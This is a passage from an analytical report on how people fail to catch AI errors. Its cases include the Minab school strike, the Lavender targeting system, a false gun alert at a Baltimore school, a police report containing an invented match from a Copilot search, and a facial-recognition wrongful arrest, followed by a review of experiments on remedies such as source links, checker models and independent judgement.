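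Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual checks on a target chosen in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison before the school strike. The order of these steps is a weakness, because the software best suited to detecting a change runs only after a person has noticed something odd.

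Another, optional process called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is also unclear whether anyone started it for this target.

These findings come from press accounts of an inquiry that began in March. Investigators submitted their results in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late September. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike. The evidence for the stale record, the missed note and the unconnected systems is still fairly strong, because several news organisations reported compatible details. The July letter also mentions a more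 serious allegation, which the senators treated as unconfirmed, that the system displayed warnings about dated intelligence and people ignored them for "expediency".

#### What AI did

US forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite imagery, intelligence databases and other data, suggests targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage afterwards. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was one component of the system.

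Sources disagree about Claude's role. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One says Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate Maven's other components and makes the system easier to use. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The sources may disagree partly because some credit Claude with what Maven as a whole does. None of them describes a model inventing anything about the school, which distinguishes Minab from the ship incident. A system that accurately reproduced the official record would have presented the school as a naval facility.

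Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed people rather than AI. They said the school was a fixed target on a list that the US had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. In their account, analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. An internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, but that is untested and would depend on someone giving the software current images or telling it to search.

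Defense One blames the pace instead, arguing that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps planners do hours or days of work in seconds. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. The time available to review each target depends heavily on the number of reviewers, which is not public. If all 1,000 needed a final look within 48 hours, ten teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target. Two teams with 24 hours would have had less than three minutes.

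Pace can't be the whole explanation, because several reviews had missed the error in the years before the war, when nobody was striking 1,000 targets a day. More time might not have helped if reviewers kept consulting the same record. The administration had also spent weeks planning the war, according to the July letter. But the final review was the last chance to catch the error, and a faster process leaves less time for the search outside the database that would have exposed it. If people did dismiss warnings for the sake of speed, that would be the best evidence that pace contributed.

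Bloomberg's September account supports parts of both views. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed outdated intelligence and imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates this, since AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon had not published the review. The post is also hostile to the administration. Overreliance is a different charge from the one Albergotti's sources rejected, because AI may have replaced some of the slower human work that could have found the error even if it played no part in creating it.

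Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. If he is right, the military sped up target production when it was already short of people to check the targets.

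Witnesses raised a similar concern at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The Minab strike illustrates this concern, because it went ahead under a US policy that already required people to select every target.

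#### Changes to Maven

Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to Keating, who cites Bloomberg's reporting from September. A second review of the same database would find the same entry. The analyst's note from 2019 could have helped save the school only if Maven had been able to search the tool that contained it, so connecting the databases may matter more than adding another review.

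Some targeting experts propose that software instead compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. The map does not depend on the military's records, and there was so much public information about the school that this check would probably have caught it. It would also produce false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, people would have to resolve 50 extra cases before the strikes, leaving less time for the other targets. There are no published results for this proposal or the Maven upgrade, so their hit and false-alarm rates are unknown.

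### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reported on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

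The army reportedly approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The military had therefore measured and accepted an error rate of about 10% beforehand. The people wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and residents who shared a name with a militant.

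Officers said they often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. They mainly confirmed that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. They did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had marked the person.

A check that confirms only that a marked person is male can catch an error only if that person is a woman. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and ten of those 100 are women. The check removes ten errors and leaves 90 among 990 names, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%. However carefully the officer carried out the check, it would miss a male civil defence worker who had been wrongly marked.

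The short check saved a great deal of time, since checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. But with an error rate of 10%, longer checks would have found many errors. If a ten-minute check caught 60% of them (both figures are invented for illustration), officers would have found one wrongly marked person in about every 17 checks, or roughly one every three hours. Operators in the earlier examples, whose systems were wrong 1% of the time, found far fewer errors for their effort. This suggests that the usual excuse for skipping checks, that errors are too rare to be worth looking for, did not apply.

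The 10% figure is the error rate in identifying people as members of an armed group. It does not measure the share of strikes that hit the wrong people or the number of bystanders killed. The figure is uncertain because it came from one early sample and may not hold for later lists. It also depended on how the army defined a militant. Officers said that the system marked more police and civil defence workers when the definition was broader.

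The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial and the officers' testimony may differ partly because the military described its rules and the officers described practice, but they directly contradict each other on whether the software identified suspected militants.

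Later reporting makes the officers' description of hurried approvals more plausible, but it does not confirm the 20-second or 10% figures. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that Israel had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and had turned to an unproven, AI-based method to find new ones on a vast scale. It also reported that the military had loosened its rules on how many civilians a strike could endanger. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack of 7 October 2023.

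### Comparing the cases

The senators' September letter groups outdated input and hallucination as sources of "spurious outputs", but an operator needs to check for each differently. Lavender's errors instead require a decision about how many errors to accept.

| | Chinese ship | School in Minab | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Intelligence related to a cargo manifest | Record listing a naval facility | Surveillance data on people in Gaza |
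| Wrong output | Nuclear weapons components on board | School listed as a military target | Non-militants marked as militants |
| Last known check | Closer look at the intelligence | Usual review 24 to 48 hours before a strike; details unclear | Mainly whether the person was a man |
| Time per check | Unknown | Unknown | About 20 seconds |
| Discovery of the error | Just before the boarding | In 2019, but the note went unseen; then after the strike | In a sample, before wide use |
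| Sourcing | Four anonymous sources, one news organisation | Several press accounts of an unreleased inquiry | Six anonymous officers; the military disputes their account |

A more accurate model would probably have prevented the ship incident, since the false claim seems to have started with the chatbot. At Minab, a more accurate model would not have helped if it had relied on the same record. A more accurate version of Lavender would have wrongly marked fewer people, but the officers' check would still have missed nearly all the remaining errors.

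Extra time would also have had different effects in each case. The analyst who wrote the ship report could have gone back to the manifest, as officials later did. Reviewers of the Minab target needed evidence from outside the database, and an extra hour with the database might only have made them more confident in its record. Lavender's reviewers could have spent extra time studying the raw intelligence, but they said nobody required them to.

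The number of decisions may also matter. Keating suggests that people who want a human in the loop have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of a US missile launch to be false and did not alert his superiors. Petrov and the officials who stopped the boarding each had to judge one alarming claim, and the consequences of acting on it were obvious. The reviewers of Maven's and Lavender's targets had to judge hundreds or thousands, most of which probably looked routine. Four cases are too few to prove that the number of decisions affected the outcomes, especially as Petrov became famous because he was right.

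## Cases in policing, security and medicine

Civilian cases are often easier to reconstruct than military ones, because school systems, inspectors and parliamentary committees publish some of what they find.

### A cancelled alert at a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, software that searches the school system's camera images for guns, sent an alert about him. Police officers later searched him and found only the crisp packet. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that they had pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

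Staff had already caught the error. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a school safety specialist from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
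| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert in about two minutes, and their decision would have counted as a success in a seeded-error test. But the principal, who had received the alert only for information, did not know they had cancelled it.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the alert was handled. According to The Banner, 15 people received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could lead someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the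 grounds. The principal was therefore checking the alert, but enlarging the image to do so may have hidden the cancellation, which came from a better check.

The message also lost its uncertainty as people passed it on. Omnilert had flagged an object for people to review, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Although ten of the recipients worked for the police, the cancellation apparently did not reach the officers on their way to the school.

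Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. Anyone who knew only that Omnilert had sent an alert should therefore have expected a false alarm, as in the earlier arithmetic on weapon detectors. The principal's call may still have been reasonable, because ignoring a real gun would have been far worse than reporting a crisp packet.

It is still unclear what set off the detector. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other image problems, while the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and training some staff and police twice a year. The school system said it had trained administrators in person before switching the software on,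 but investigators could not verify this because they received no attendance logs.

### A football match that never happened

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match against Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, relying heavily on disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax in 2024. Eight days after the decision, the force gave the group a written report stating that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs had played no such match.

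An interviewee from the force told inspectors that the claim was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026), lists eight inaccuracies in the force's report, four of which are shown in the table.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
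|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

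Not everything in the table came from Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the figure of 5,000 officers as a "professional assumption". The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but it does not trace every claim to its source.

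The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it appeared only in the 24 October report, which came after the ban. Some AI-derived claims about Amsterdam appeared earlier, in a letter the force sent to the group's chair on 10 October. Cooke found that the force's oral briefing on the day of the ban did not repeat the letter's errors, although he thought they would have been in the commanders' minds. The IOPC (2026), the police watchdog for England and Wales, says the 24 October report underpinned the ban, which does not fit these dates. The report still mattered, because the group's chair had said it would be the basis for a completely fresh look at the decision.

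Time pressure is a poor explanation for the invented match. The force had more than a week between the ban and the report, and looking up a past football match takes about a minute. Pressure may have contributed, since Aston Villa had asked for the 16 October meeting to be held earlier than planned and it is unclear how busy the staff were. But the staff had far more time than the people in the experiments, who had seconds to decide.

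Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments. This would explain the errors about Amsterdam well, since they mostly made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous. The pathology experts similarly gave an AI's estimate more weight when it shared their own mistake. Confirmation bias explains the invented match less well, because a past fixture is a background detail that readers may not think to question. The force had a routine safeguard in its intelligence unit, but not all of the report's information had passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

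The advisory group had a second chance to catch errors. On 9 October, its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale for excluding away fans, and the police replied with the letter containing the AI-derived claims. The committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. Asking for more evidence can itself add errors if the people responding look for material that supports the recommendation and do not verify it.

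It also took the force weeks to find out where the match had come from. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the source was "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it was a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot, which staff had used without authorisation. As with the report on the Chinese ship, senior people relied on text without knowing AI had helped produce it, so they had no particular reason to look for invented facts.

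In August 2026, the IOPC announced conduct investigations into Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleged that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It had not yet reached any findings.

### A face match and a second look

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, ran the photograph from a fake card through software from Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of pictures from the internet. The software returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. West Fargo police passed this result on to Fargo police at their request.

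Fargo detectives then wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photographs of the woman in the bank to the software, as the police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Even a perfect match would have identified only the face on the fake card, and Zibolski pointed out that the person carrying such a card may not be the person pictured on it.

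A Fargo detective also looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect because of her facial features, body type and hair. The local station WDAY reported these details from court documents, and the forum user rainwall reposted its report. Lipps told WDAY that the Fargo police never called to question her.

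A second look at a face is a weak test of a face match, because the software has already searched for people who look like the suspect. As a hypothetical example, suppose a database covers 100 million women and one in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to pass a detective's comparison. About 1,000 women would pass, and at most one would be guilty. The detective therefore needed a different kind of evidence, such as where Lipps had been on the days of the fraud.

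US Marshals arrested the woman in Tennessee on 14 July, on a warrant a judge had signed on 1 July. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports, citing her fundraising page, that her lawyer in Fargo obtained bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after more than five months. The AI match does not necessarily account for all of that time. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to her lawsuit, she spent part of it in Tennessee while the authorities there resolved alleged probation violations unrelated to the fraud.

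The detectives, the prosecutor's office and then the judge could each have stopped the case before the arrest. Zibolski acknowledged that his detectives had overlooked steps and that the prosecutor's office had then reviewed the file, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). Extra reviewers add little if each one reads a file built on the same resemblance. West Fargo police had the same match but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

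The detectives also failed to send the surveillance photographs to a state intelligence centre whose staff are trained in facial recognition. Zibolski sent them in March 2026, and the centre returned other possible suspects. The warrant came weeks after the fraud, so a deadline of seconds or minutes does not explain the omission, just as it does not explain the invented match in Birmingham.

Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. She alleges in her complaint that her build, facial features and tattoos differ from those of the woman in the video. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges but can charge her again.

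### Invented passages in medical transcripts

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Speech recognition models like those in these tools generate text word by word, much as language models do, and can write sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper as it stood in 2023. About 1% of its transcriptions contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions included harmful content, such as violence or false associations. Inventions were more common for people whose speech contained longer pauses. The model has nothing to transcribe during a pause, so inventing speech there resembles a vision-language model describing a missing image.

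A rate of 1% per recording can add up over a long conversation. If a consultation consisted of 30 such recordings and each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 26% of consultations would contain some. But the study tested a system from 2023 and did not use medical consultations, so its figures cannot be used to estimate the error rates of the tools that hospitals use now.

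A doctor who reads the draft straight after the consultation can compare it with her memory. She might notice an invented drug but miss an invented "no chest pain", especially at the end of a day with 20 patients. The recording is the only complete evidence of the conversation that is independent of the transcript. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose medical transcription tool is based on Whisper, deleted the original audio for reasons of "data safety". Deleting the audio protects patients from a leak, but it also means that nobody can check a disputed sentence against what was said. Comparing the transcript with the finished note does not help, because the software would have written the note from the transcript and an invention would appear in both.

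Deletion also prevents the hospital from counting the affected notes if it learns a year later that one version of the software invented drug names. Inspectors in the West Midlands had the same problem with a record written by a person. An officer had taken handwritten notes of a video call with the Dutch police, turned them into an email and thrown the notes away. Nobody had recorded the call, and the participants' accounts differed, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

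Spotting an AI tool's false statement does not help if the correction is lost. In July 2025, Fortune reported that a London patient without diabetes had been invited to a diabetes screening after an AI tool called Annie produced a summary for his medical record that falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. An NHS representative said a staff member had spotted the mistake but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. This explanation comes from one representative, and it describes an interruption rather than a deadline. At Kenwood High School, too, people recognised the error but others acted on it anyway.

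### What incident reports leave out

An error enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone then reports it:

> reported cases = outputs × share wrong × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

The table applies this to two imaginary hospitals that each use 10,000 AI outputs and report a fifth of the errors they notice.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
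| Wrong outputs | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) |
| Errors noticed | 50 (50%) | 20 (5%) |
| Cases reported | 10 | 4 |
| Errors nobody notices | 50 | 380 |

Hospital B reports fewer cases, although its system is wrong four times as often and its staff miss almost all of the errors. If its staff caught more errors, its reports would rise and it would appear to be getting worse.

Errors that people catch in time are also mostly missing from public records. The Kenwood alert became news because armed police came. If the principal had seen the cancellation, staff would have dealt with the alert quietly, as they did with thousands of others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, has an entry for the Kenwood alert. The database accepts variants of a known incident even if nobody has reported those variants elsewhere, which implies that its ordinary entries need an outside report.

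Public cases also overrepresent errors whose victims can object. Lipps knew she had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records supported her. But a patient may never read an invented sentence in their notes, and missed threats seldom become public, as the Chinese ship case suggested.

The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, lists more than a dozen people whom US police wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition. This count is a minimum, but it shows that the early cases were not isolated. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police ran, how many led to arrests and how many of those arrests were wrong, including any in which an innocent person pleaded guilty or never learned that facial recognition had led police to them.

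## What helps operators catch more errors in the time they have

Experiments can show which remedies work if they measure how many wrong outputs operators catch, how many correct outputs they wrongly reject and how long they take. A remedy can easily improve one of these figures by making another worse, and few studies report all three. Incident reports can't show which remedies work, because they leave out most of the errors that people catch.

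### Withholding doubtful answers

A model that abstains when it is unsure leaves the operator fewer errors to catch. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, withholding an answer when two attempts disagreed removed 68% of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and 14% of its correct ones. This check takes none of the operator's time, and its d′ is about 1.5, the same as operator A's in the section on measurement.

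The operator then has to find about 30 of every 100 answers without help, and about 13% of the remaining answers are still wrong.

### Links to sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured all three things in an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight difficult questions and showed them answers from a fictional model, Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The times in the table are averages over right and wrong answers.

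| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 79 seconds |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 82 seconds |

People caught few errors in any condition, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test. Explanations mainly made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Sources helped them catch more errors and reject fewer correct answers, but added about 20 seconds per question. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain in errors caught.

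Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. People rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't, but they also spent about two minutes on a question when they opened one, compared with about one minute when they didn't. Part of the difference in rejection rates may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and false or irrelevant links would presumably help less. Placing the evidence in the same window as the output should make people use it more, judging by how often participants opened it in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

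An explanation that contradicts itself can help operators catch a wrong answer. People rejected 30% of Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% when it was consistent. Only a few of Theta's explanations contained contradictions, and better models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave operators with fewer such clues.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested whether explanations increase negative consultations. They had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was associated with fewer negative consultations. But people who saw it as more transparent also tended to trust the AI's competence more and to feel that it was responsible for the decision,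 and both of these were associated with more negative consultations. The study found no comparable effect on positive consultations, in which people correct a mistake by following good advice.

Whether explanations do harm overall therefore depends on which effect is larger, and that could differ between workplaces. The evidence that explanations act through trust and the feeling of responsibility is also weaker than evidence for an overall effect would be, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. People who already trusted AI may simply have followed more bad advice.

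In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

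Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists mainly by making them more likely to accept correct diagnoses. The researchers conclude that it helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output, which sometimes included a brief explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so some of the benefit came from better advice. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often with the list of five, accepting its first diagnosis 80% of the time when both it and the explanation were wrong. These comparisons are rough because each format was wrong on only four to seven cases, and not always the same ones.

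Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict may avoid this trade-off. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. A second model had already searched the web and checked each sentence, and different groups saw different parts of its work. The table gives the share of correct judgements on the 280 sentences the checking model was least sure about.

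| Shown to the person | Checking model right | Checking model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The small rise in the last column was not statistically significant, but the evidence did no harm when the checking model was wrong. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts, they were right on up to 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had misjudged.

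The benefit faded with practice. In a later round, people working unaided had become much more accurate. Showing the evidence no longer helped, and showing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made people perform worse. An organisation that tests a remedy on new staff may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

### Ratings from other models

A warning can also come from models other than the one that wrote the output. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of altered ChatGPT recommendations, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They gave six written cases to 72 doctors who had AI training. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

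One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on the average of three models' ratings. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registered plan, the three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also produced the recommendations. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

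The trial can't show which cue helped, because the same doctors received both. The benchmark figure may have made them more suspicious of every recommendation, which would change their criterion. The lights may have drawn their attention to the incorrect recommendations, which would raise their sensitivity. Separating the two effects would take two more groups, one with only the benchmark figure and one with only the lights.

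The score also covers all six cases, so it reflects both catching errors and using correct recommendations well. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. The score does not measure how much time the cues take.

The lights may also have worked better than they would in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors. Models can be good at finding planted errors, and Peh and colleagues found that their model corrected every one. GPT-5.1 would be more likely to miss a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself, and perhaps the other two raters would be too.

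Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

> share of false claims both accept = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), both models accept the same false claim 4% of the time. In tests of 15 open models, the average correlation between text answers was about 0.25. At that correlation, both accept it 8% of the time, so the second model catches 60% of the first one's errors instead of 80%.

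Choosing a checker model from another developer may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own error rate mattered more than its family, so choosing an accurate checker usually helps more than choosing one from a different family.

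However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that were individually accurate and between models from the same developer. Models can also make the same error because they share a source, as would happen if Maven's new second review used the same outdated database as the first.

Taking a vote among many models doesn't remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, better than the average model (about 75%) but worse than the best one (90.5%). The vote fell short of the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave weak and strong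 models equal weight.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some errors that two models share, even when no one knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the test. The check can't expose an error if both models accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one.

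### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An operator who records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on that answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), where people judged whether defendants were guilty. Participants saw a supposed AI system's assessment either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when participants saw them before judging.

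Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, software that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia are likely to reoffend. Officials see the software's assessment first, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite. That figure alone doesn't show how many errors officials miss, but the procedure doesn't require them to make an independent judgement.

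In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people with timers followed poor advice less often when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. But they were slower, and at that pace they would get through about 22 cases in 20 minutes instead of 29.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice also tend to reject good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Answering first therefore suits work where following a wrong output is much worse than ignoring a correct one.

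Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. In a simulation that recombined answers from their ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The table applies their average rates to the 1,000 cases from the section on measurement.

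| | AI gives advice | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected, of 230 | 104 | about 61 |
| Correct AI answers rejected, of 770 | 139 | about 61 |
| Cases that need a second person | 0 | about 340 |

Separate judgements are more accurate overall but catch fewer of the AI's errors. In disagreements, the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. On these figures, the method misses about 43 more errors than ordinary advice and wrongly rejects about 78 fewer correct answers. It is therefore worse if missing an error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, which could easily be true of a missed brain haemorrhage.

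Where misses are that serious, an organisation could instead investigate every disagreement between the person and the AI. This would flag 130 of the 230 wrong answers, more than either method in the table catches, but also 210 of the 770 correct ones. It would still miss the 100 cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake.

Separate judgements also require more work, since a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to senior experts, who would see only the disputed cases.

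### Telling operators where the system fails

Telling people that a system can make errors seems to improve their checking more than reminding them of their responsibility. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those given only general information, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. This fits the flight simulations, in which telling students to verify instructions and telling pilots they were accountable made little difference.

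People who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this is only a correlation. More checking takes more time, and a general warning may lead people to reject correct outputs more often too. A specific warning should be more useful because the operator then knows which outputs to doubt. For example, a hospital could tell its doctors that an X-ray tool often misses disease behind the heart, so they can look there first.

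### Checking the most doubtful outputs first

In the earlier queue example, the reviewers had time for full checks of only a third of the outputs, or 40 an hour. Choosing those at random caught 1.8 of the six errors. If the reviewers instead choose the 40 about which the model is least sure, and these contain 80% of the errors, full checks with the same 90% hit rate catch:

> 6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 4.3 errors

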